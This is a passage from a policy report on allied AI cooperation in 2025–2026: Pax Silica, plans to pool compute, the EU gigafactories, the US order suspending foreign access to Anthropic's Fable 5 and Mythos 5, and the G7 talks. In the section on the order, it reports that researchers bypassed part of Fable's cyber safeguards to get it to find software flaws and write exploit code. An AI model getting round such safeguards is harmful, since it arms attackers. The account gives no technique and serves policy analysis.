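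The letter would have asked for more than its recipients had promised. The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid its signatories from joining other groups, and at least ten of the 35 addressees had not signed it, having agreed only to the looser statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, saw the letter as an attempt to compensate for the framework's lack of binding force. It would have done so by adding a condition after governments had signed.

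Reuters could not learn when the department planned to send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and the department declined to comment on leaked documents. By early December there was no public sign that the department had sent it or any government had answered. China objected that making countries choose would hinder progress and serve nobody, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

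Washington was asking for a stricter separation from China than it practiced itself. In January it had eased its rules on selling chips to Chinese companies, and President Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen when its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The draft concerned membership in a Chinese organization, not trade, but a small country may not find that distinction persuasive.

### What the group adds to existing chokepoints

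Supporters of Pax Silica can point to how many chokepoints in the chip supply chain its participants hold. The home governments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers have all signed the declaration, endorsed its principles or come in through the EU. Bean accepts much of the criticism of the group but still considers it the best available format.

But governments held these chokepoints, and had used some of them against China, before Pax Silica existed. The group adds more at the raw-materials end of the supply chain. China has a near monopoly on several critical minerals and used that position in the trade war that began in 2025. This is the best argument for admitting countries such as Kazakhstan. A club of democracies could withhold chips from China, but would find it harder to replace Chinese minerals, or to finance as many data centers without the Gulf.

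The declaration's loose wording let the group grow from 7 to 25 signatories in about eight months, whereas a treaty that needed approval from each country's parliament would have taken years. But mines and factories still take years to build, and most of the group's announced projects remained plans at the end of 2026.

Fedasiuk argues that the projects will hold the members together because the cost of switching away from American technology, which Lu and Winter-Levy also noted, will last for decades. He also sees diplomatic value in a project that both Israel and Qatar support. Although trade has often failed to keep the peace, he thinks AI is different because the members are building one enormous thing together and share in its success.

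Difficulty of leaving is a doubtful basis for a partnership, because it also makes it harder for a member to object when Washington changes the terms. Fedasiuk himself warns that treating partners as "vassals rather than stakeholders" would produce a backlash. The declaration contains little to prevent that. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS issued its November chip rule, which treats Singapore as a diversion risk and favors American companies there over British and Japanese ones. Singapore, Britain and Japan are founding members of Pax Silica, but the group gave them no formal way to contest the rule. Qatar got its chips through a separate agreement with Washington. The United States still decides alone on chips, the issue that matters most to many partners. The new working groups could give members more influence if they can discuss American export rules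 as well as their own.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. The point about costs is right, since buyers who avoid the cheapest supplier pay more. But China's own controls on minerals give other countries a reason to pay for a second source.

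Pax Silica does very little about the dangers of the models themselves. Its members protect supply chains from disruption and technology from theft, and a stolen model is dangerous. But even a secure model can help a user make a weapon, or can itself escape its developer's control. O'Keefe and Belfield had wanted to use almost the same chokepoints to make countries accept tests for such abilities. The governments already have some of the means to do this, because seven of the ten members of the AI safety institutes' network have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. They have not connected the network's work to Pax Silica, and requiring tests would be hard to reconcile with the AI Opportunity Statement's preference for light regulation.

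## Plans for democracies to pool computing power, 2025 and 2026

Governments that joined Pax Silica still depended on American companies for their best chips and AI models. Two groups of researchers drew up plans for democracies to gain more computing power of their own. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists, mostly from Europe and Canada, proposed that middle powers build frontier models together without the United States. In June 2026, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States and other democracies build data centers across their territories and dominate the AI supply chain together. Only the first plan kept the joint training of frontier models from Belfield's allied project of 2024, which would have included the United States and its allies.

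### The choice between dependence and weakness

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers to contribute to a frontier model, but not enough of them to keep building such models alone. Bengio, a co-author, had proposed a network of labs in democracies two years earlier. He and his colleagues expected a partnership among these countries to protect democratic values, but they defined bridge powers by their capabilities and did not say which countries should join.

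Supporters of pooling computing power argued that a country without a frontier model has to choose between dependence and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy its sensitive data, raise prices, withhold the best models or cut off service. If it avoids these risks by using little AI, its companies and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use more. The gap could widen quickly once AI does much of the research on new AI.

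The memo compares four ways for such a country to get advanced AI.

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Independent? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Yes, but several months behind | No, the supplier can refuse service | Yes, at first |
| Use open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Support national companies | No, efforts are too scattered | Partly | No, each country pays for its own infrastructure |
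| Build models with other countries | Achievable | Yes | Yes, members share the cost |

Open models are the most serious alternative to the partnership, because they cost little and are often good enough. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged that some were only about three months behind the best closed models in certain abilities. But licenses can forbid important uses, as Meta's did for most military work. Governments may also stop companies from publishing models that could help someone make a weapon, and open models would then fall further behind. A country that always follows the leaders also has to keep paying to catch up, while the leaders reinvest their profits.

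There is a real risk that companies will stop publishing their models. By August 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese models. Licenses are a smaller problem, because a model that a government has already downloaded keeps working whatever its developer later decides.

### What the middle powers could contribute

According to the memo, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. In an October 2025 database of known clusters, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s and China 231,000. The other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, about 7 percent of the American figure. The database covers only part of the world's chips, so these ratios are more useful than the totals.

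Pooling suits training because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it. Ten countries that split the cost of one training run equally each pay a tenth of what it would cost them alone. The cost of running a finished model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users.

Abecassis and colleagues estimated the future cost, in billions of dollars, of the largest training runs and clusters. They multiplied 2025 figures by the average annual growth of earlier years, which was 2.4 times for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters.

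| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These estimates were probably too low. The memo notes that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 to 10 billion by 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent one of xAI's clusters, according to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). At that rate, a year's rent is more than twice the memo's estimated purchase price for the largest cluster of 2026. The table also covers only one training run and one cluster, but a developer needs several runs and many experiments for each generation of models.

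Abecassis and colleagues counted on computing power from machines that Europe already had or was planning. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and a French one was due in 2026. They expected the EU to have five "gigafactories", very large AI data centers with more than 100,000 chips each, by 2027. The partnership could rent more capacity at first, but they wanted it to rely as little as possible on computers that outsiders owned or hosted.

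The evidence on talent is less convincing. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 worked in or came from a country other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent 20 years in California therefore counts as potential talent for the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues thought many such people would come home for high salaries, enough computing power and a responsible project, but the count doesn't show how many would.

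They saw data as less of an obstacle, since most of what developers use is on the public internet. The expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples, and members could split that cost. Companies in member countries might also let the partnership use their private data.

### How the partnership would work

The memo bases the partnership on joint projects such as CERN and Airbus. The partnership would have a few central sites where its best researchers could work together, and other computers spread among the members. Countries could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and their rights to use the AI models might depend on how much they put in. Some could join as founders and others only as research partners. Governments would oversee the project, but its managers could act without every member's agreement.

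Abecassis and colleagues did not say whether the partnership would publish its models, license them or run them centrally, and they gave no voting rules or total budget.

The partnership would also need American chips. According to a note in the memo, sufficient computing power means "U.S.-produced GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Members would no longer depend on American models, but the US government could still refuse them the next generation of chips.

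### A model data center in ten countries

The Carnegie plan treats American participation as an advantage. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that more of the world's computing power should be in democracies, because a government can tax, inspect and regulate the data centers on its territory. Phillips-Robins advised Gina Raimondo at the Commerce Department while it was drafting the January 2025 chip rule.

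To find out why companies build data centers where they do, the researchers modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. They calculated its value in each country as its earnings over twelve years, minus its costs, plus what it would be worth at the end. They discounted later income by about 6 percent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less to a company.

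Most of the income comes from renting out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial price of $10 an hour. In the model, customers use the chips 70 percent of the time and the owner replaces them every four years. Once full, the site earns nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged two versions, one in which the company waits for a grid connection and another in which it starts with its own gas turbines.

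An American site was worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various changes would destroy, in millions of dollars.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of 12 months | 543 |
| Power prices double | 441 |
| Delay of 6 months | 353 |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | 338 |
| Power prices rise by half | 221 |
| The United States imposes moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

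Phillips-Robins and colleagues round the cost of a one-year delay to $550 million. Most of this cost comes from the 6% discount rate. At that rate, $10 billion of value received a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of about $570 million, which is close to the model's result. The company can run the site for a year longer at the end, so it does not lose a whole year's revenue, which would be more than $2 billion. The cost of a six-month delay looks too high by comparison because the model counts costs and income in whole years.

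A delay costs about 25 percent more than doubling power prices and about 60 percent more than losing the tax incentives. Electricity prices have a limited effect because a US site spends under 5 percent of its revenue on power. Chips and other computer equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building a data center, and they cost about the same everywhere.

The model may even understate the losses from delay for a company such as OpenAI. A developer that gets its chips sooner can train a better AI system, win customers and use the system to speed up its own research, and rental income doesn't include these benefits.

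But the delay costs more than a doubling of the power bill only while data centers are very profitable. The loss from a delay is a percentage of the site's value, while the extra power cost is the same however much the chips earn. The two losses would be equal if the site's value fell by about 19 percent. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the value by 8.5 percent, so a fall in revenue of about 11 percent would be enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when profits are low.

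The result also applies less well to countries with expensive electricity, such as Britain, where industrial prices are about three times American ones. If the model's figures are extended to that price, a site would lose about $880 million, as much as it would from an 18-month delay. Britain has good reason to worry about power prices as well as delays.

### Build times and what governments could do

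Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a typical project takes from approval until its first chips are running.

| Country | Months | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve data centers first |
| United States | 24 | Companies build in welcoming states such as Texas and use their own gas turbines |
| Britain | 34 | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and up to five or more elsewhere |
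| South Korea | 40 | Grid upgrades often run late |
| Germany | 42 | The grid is one of Europe's most congested |

Most of the other countries took between two and three years. The ranking by value follows these times closely, with the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

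The American estimate draws on a list of 23 large projects. The estimates for other countries are less certain, and the UAE's depends heavily on a forecast for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. The estimates also leave out the time spent finding a site and getting early permits, so they may understate the differences between countries.

The model assumes that chips earn the same revenue everywhere, but South Korea is a notable exception. In January 2026, cloud companies charged 23 percent more there to rent an older generation of chips. If a new site could permanently charge that much more, its value would rise by almost 40 percent, far more than it would lose from South Korea's slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that these prices are for running models, not training them, and may change as more data centers open.

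They concluded that governments should make construction faster instead of subsidizing it. Companies often ask for grid connections they may never use, and industry insiders told them that two thirds of the requests disappear when developers have to pay. Governments could charge a fee for requests and give priority to projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades. They could also reward data centers that use less power when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimated that if they did so 1 percent of the time, the United States and the EU would have room for another 110 gigawatts of data centers.

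Texas connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading its transmission lines, and reduces the plants' output when the lines are full. A plant there waits two to three years for a connection, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Other governments could copy this rule without spending much public money.

The coalition would be a loose network with no central organization. Its members could approve one another's investments faster, accept one another's safety tests and jointly finance mines. Countries with strong AI institutes could study the dangers of frontier models together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggested a new version of the January 2025 chip rule. It would again favor members, but the United States would negotiate it with its allies.

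### The place of the UAE

Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not propose to exclude the country at the top of their ranking, a monarchy. They wanted the United States to keep working with the Gulf states for their energy and money, but not to rely on them too heavily, given their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war.

The Gulf states also have a limited electricity supply. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. Some customers need a data center nearby or have to keep data in their own country, so data centers in the Gulf cannot serve such customers in Japan or Germany.

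The ranking excludes the effects of the war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined separately. If a short war delayed projects by six months and raised insurance and shipping costs, a site in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. A longer war that delayed projects by a year would make the UAE site worth 7.8 percent less, putting it in sixth place.

Even without a war, the UAE's cost advantage over the United States is only 3.5 percent, so democracies won't necessarily lose to it. Its advantage over slower democracies such as Germany is much larger, so a company that followed the model would build in Abu Dhabi or Texas before building near Frankfurt.

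The authors' case for hosting computing power makes this harder to dismiss. They compare a country with many data centers to a member of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and think even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could give it influence if it could threaten to switch the machines off. That would apply to the UAE as much as to Australia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose using faster approvals and favorable export rules to steer companies toward democracies, but they do not say how much computing power in the Gulf would be too much.

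### The price of a frontier model

Anton Leicht, also a researcher at Carnegie, published the most detailed assessment of whether middle powers could build a frontier model. He wrote the essay in June 2026, days after a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. He estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
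|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Rented computing power until the data centers open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of American coding agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht based the number of chips on what one leading American lab was planning to add. He said his figures might be far off but thought they had the right order of magnitude. Staff would be expensive because the project would have to pay cash to people who now own shares in American labs. Seven founders would each get a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

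The total comes to $125 billion a year. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That averages about $140 billion each, so pooled resources could nearly match the spending of one of them. The cost would be about half a percent of the combined yearly economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht thought most likely to join.

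Leicht doubted that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also offer one member new data centers and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He wanted members to hand over most of their contributions at the start, with no way to get them back.

Even with enough money, members could not buy the chips if the United States refused to sell them. Leicht proposed that members threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries took part, memory chips. He hoped that Nvidia, which needs these supplies, would then persuade the US government to let the sales continue. Brookings advised against such threats because they could provoke the confrontation the middle powers want to avoid. The US chip rule of November 2026 again lets most allies buy chips without a license,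 but the US government can change it without their consent.

Leicht called the project the only serious route to full independence in AI but expected it would not happen, because cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a technology whose importance many of them doubt. He thought deals for access to American models, and contributions that make the United States need its allies, were more promising for now.

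### The EU gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories show how much money governments have been willing to commit. The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest by June. On July 30, 2026, it opened bidding for up to seven sites, with €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of public funding, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors.

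At Leicht's prices, €30 billion would pay for about an eighth of the chips and data centers his project needs. On average, each of the five American companies spends that much roughly every three months.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), companies have to finance the construction of the gigafactories, while the EU and its member states promise to buy time on the computers once they are running. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states have to contribute at least as much. Companies can use the promised income to raise money from investors.

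Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the budget that begins in 2028, which member states have not yet agreed on. Stan (2026) also pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still be American.

The remaining capacity needs customers, and American cloud companies may be among the largest. The rules let them sign up as early customers and exempt the services they run from some of the conditions on European control. A bidder with such customers must show how it will attract more European customers over time. Open Future saw a contradiction in relying on the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The arrangement makes commercial sense because a half-empty data center would fail, but it leaves less computing power for a joint European model.

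Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time together, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Up to four of the seven projects will be medium-sized, and each of these can initially receive up to €100 million from the EU, about 2 percent of the €4 to 5 billion the Commission expects a site to cost. A medium-sized site was to start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 116 days. In December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene was already running about 100,000 GB200s, which are much faster than H100s.

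Bids were originally due on November 12, 2026, but on November 5 EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing partnership, moved the deadline for the medium-sized projects to February 4, 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their contributions. Bidding for the other projects was to close on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, the telecom operator Telia and three other companies said in November they would bid together for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region.

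The Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues criticized the long process of consultation and bidding, which they thought would direct money to sites that take much longer to build than commercial ones.

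### Whether second place is worth having

In the multinational memo, Abecassis and colleagues argued that the project's members would not need to match American spending, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had come fairly close to the frontier with much less money. They said a public project could concentrate on reliability and new methods of reasoning, since it would not have to serve a mass market or make a quick profit.

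Leicht agreed that the project would need fewer chips than a company with millions of customers. But he called the low costs reported for Chinese models misleading, because they cover only the main training run. Developers also pay for failed experiments, further training after that run, and the AI agents that do much of their programming. He thought new methods were worth some investment, but that an American lab with more chips would probably be the first to find one that worked.

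Abecassis and colleagues also argued that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because members would have better data, more researchers and computers they could use for other purposes. Leicht thought a model that was always a few months behind was a poor reason to start such a project. A country could buy something better as long as the United States kept selling access, and a weaker model would not protect it from those with the best ones if the United States stopped.

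A temporary interruption, like the one under the American order of June 2026, falls between these two cases. A somewhat weaker model could keep hospitals and companies working until it ended. That backup is valuable, but a government can get much of it from existing open models for far less than $500 billion.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argued that a bloc without the United States would be too small to compete with China, or would need unequal partnerships with countries such as the UAE. They found allies' worries about American reliability understandable but still considered American technology and capital indispensable. But nothing in their loose coalition would stop Washington from cutting off its partners. A chip agreement negotiated between the United States and those partners would protect them more, if it limited what Washington could do alone.

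Brookings recommended a narrower goal than either plan, with middle powers concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It saw little commercial reason for these countries to build another general-purpose model when good Chinese ones cost almost nothing to use. Even the narrower goal would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than governments have offered.

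Part of the money could come from existing public budgets. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion worth of goods and services a year. Committing 1 percent of that to AI systems from member countries would amount to €20 billion a year, twice the public funding for the gigafactories. Brookings wanted Europe, Japan and South Korea to open such purchases to one another's companies and make the commitments binding.

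Brookings compared Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud. Airbus was a company with its own capital and airplane orders to fill, whereas Gaia-X was an association that wrote standards and had little money and no product that anyone was responsible for. Brookings suggested starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, in which 44 companies and organizations have invested. Noetra plans to have a first broad model around 2028 and will train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

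## Foreign access to frontier models and the G7 proposals, mid-2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Earlier disputes over access had mostly been about chips. People in allied countries used American models over the internet much as Americans did, and even the January 2025 chip rule had put no new limits on that. After the order, allied governments wanted a coalition with the United States to give them dependable access to the models. Dario Amodei had published a plan for such a coalition two days before the order. Five days after the order, he, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had lunch with G7 leaders.

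### Amodei's six aims

Most of Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, is about American domestic policy. In 2025 Anthropic had supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures, but Amodei now wanted binding rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a training compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He was responding largely to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected customers because it could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

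The last policy section of the essay proposes a global coalition of democracies with six aims:

- Members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines, and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies face compatible standards, and their police and intelligence agencies would track terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.
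- They would spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by aligning their rules for approving new drugs, and help bring those benefits to developing countries.
- They would defend one another with AI, and make sure they had enough drones, cyber defenses and classified computing power.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties at home.
- They would coordinate economic support if AI destroyed many jobs, because an employment crisis can spread across borders.

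Amodei's 2024 entente strategy relied on chips, military superiority and shared benefits. The new plan keeps these and adds common safety rules, help with job losses and the commitment against repression. Countries would have to make that commitment to join, so the UAE, a member of Pax Silica, could hardly do so without changing how it governs.

Amodei wanted the coalition to grow in steps. Democracies with similar values would start it, and countries with less in common could join later if they met its standards. Members would get large benefits, and he wanted the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, so other countries would have a strong reason to join. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, he thought the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

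The strength of that reason depends on how much AI changes the balance of power. Amodei thought that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If so, few countries could safely stay outside. But a member that lost access to the best models would be almost as exposed as an outsider, and none of the six aims guarantees members access to one another's models. Members would share chips, but most have no company that could use them to build a frontier model.

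Amodei did not name founding members or say who would judge whether a country met the standards. *Common Code* had been much more specific about both in 2020. Amodei thanked Richard Fontaine, co-author of the T-12 proposal from the same period, for comments on drafts of the essay.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

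Researchers at Amazon then found a way around part of them. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees.

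*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the "is-informed" letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed. Such a letter requires a particular company to get a license for particular exports as soon as the department informs it. The department does not have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. Anthropic had to comply at once, whereas companies had four months to prepare for the January 2025 chip rule.

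The department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but it called several other features of the order new.

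The department had previously controlled a model's weights, but never the model itself. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The department had also used a provision about particular countries to justify requiring licenses for foreigners everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

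Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The published evidence for the order was weak. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the code that exploited one of them. Barring foreigners from Fable would therefore not have denied Chinese hackers this particular ability.

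Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Officials may have feared a more serious failure, in which a method for removing all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Nobody had found such a method by the end of June. A ban based on nationality would also have been an odd response to that risk, because it would not have stopped American criminals from using the method.

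Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the Commerce Department's order, Amodei had asked for the government to have this power, along with independent testing and protection against political favoritism. The order used export law to block a model without either safeguard. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the order was in effect a licensing system.

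### Trusted partners and the end of the order

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. According to Anthropic, the approved partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement, under which its upcoming GPT-5.6 models would go first to government-approved partners.

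The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

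The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious misuse, and computing power for testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Ratings would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A government could use such a scale to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one before deciding whether to act.

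Foreign organizations were still waiting for Mythos when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to its international partners.

### How allied governments reacted

The order made no exception for close allies, even though Britain's institute had helped test Fable. For these two models, it treated Canadians and Britons more strictly than the January 2025 rule had treated Saudis, who could have kept using American models online.

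Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded on June 14 that it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said he did not think anybody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to learn from the episode and find other suppliers.

European leaders were angrier. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to a Euronews (2026) headline. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the United States had begun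 to use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, found that politicians who otherwise disagree had joined the calls for European AI, including Gabriel Attal of Macron's party and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Meanwhile, the EU negotiated with the White House over access because Anthropic could not restore it without American permission, The Next Web (2026) reported on June 25.

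The order also undermined the American policy of getting other countries to rely on American technology. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Companies were applying that month to join the American AI Exports Program, and Brookings wrote that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy".

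The immediate damage was small because Fable had been on sale for only three days, customers could go back to older models, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. A longer ban on a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more damage, and allied governments now knew that the department could impose one with a letter.

### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met from June 15 to 17 in Évian-les-Bains, France. On the last day they had lunch with AI executives and the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. France had invited AI companies from India and every G7 country. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took the guest list as a sign that G7 members other than the United States wanted their own AI industries as well as cooperation with Washington. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere,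 told the leaders that democracies should try to build the world's second most capable AI as well as the best.

The lunch was private, so most accounts come from unnamed participants and the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays CNBC's report that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on "structured access to frontier AI models", trade chips and important components without China, and work together on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. His essay the week before had covered most of this, but access to models was new and addressed the allies' complaint.

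Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

Altman proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing models, impartially analyze their abilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the forum would be for democratic countries. He hoped that common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

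Common standards could help with access in some cases. If Washington worried that a foreign customer would let a model be stolen, an agreed security test could show that the customer was reliable. But common standards would not have prevented the order of June 12, because the government acted on a suspected flaw in an American product and no ally had broken a rule. To protect access, the United States would also have to limit its right to cut members off, for instance by promising to consult them first or to exempt them from emergency orders.

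Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, two people told CNBC. He compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he had chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators use it to agree on standards, but it cannot force members to put them into their own law. China is a member, so Carney's model was more inclusive than the club of democracies Lehane described.

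President Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be very careful with it", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

The lunch produced no binding commitments. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its opportunities and risks, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". The leaders did not mention a new forum or access to American models.

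Leaders had also discussed giving foreign "trusted partners" access to the models. Stargardter reports that these partners could have been countries or companies, and that Macron expected progress within weeks. At his closing press conference, Macron said the leaders had agreed to work on a "platform for cooperation" among several democracies (Macron 2026, *G7*). Its members would write common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats. Ministers were to finalize the work in September.

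### Altman's offer of July 1

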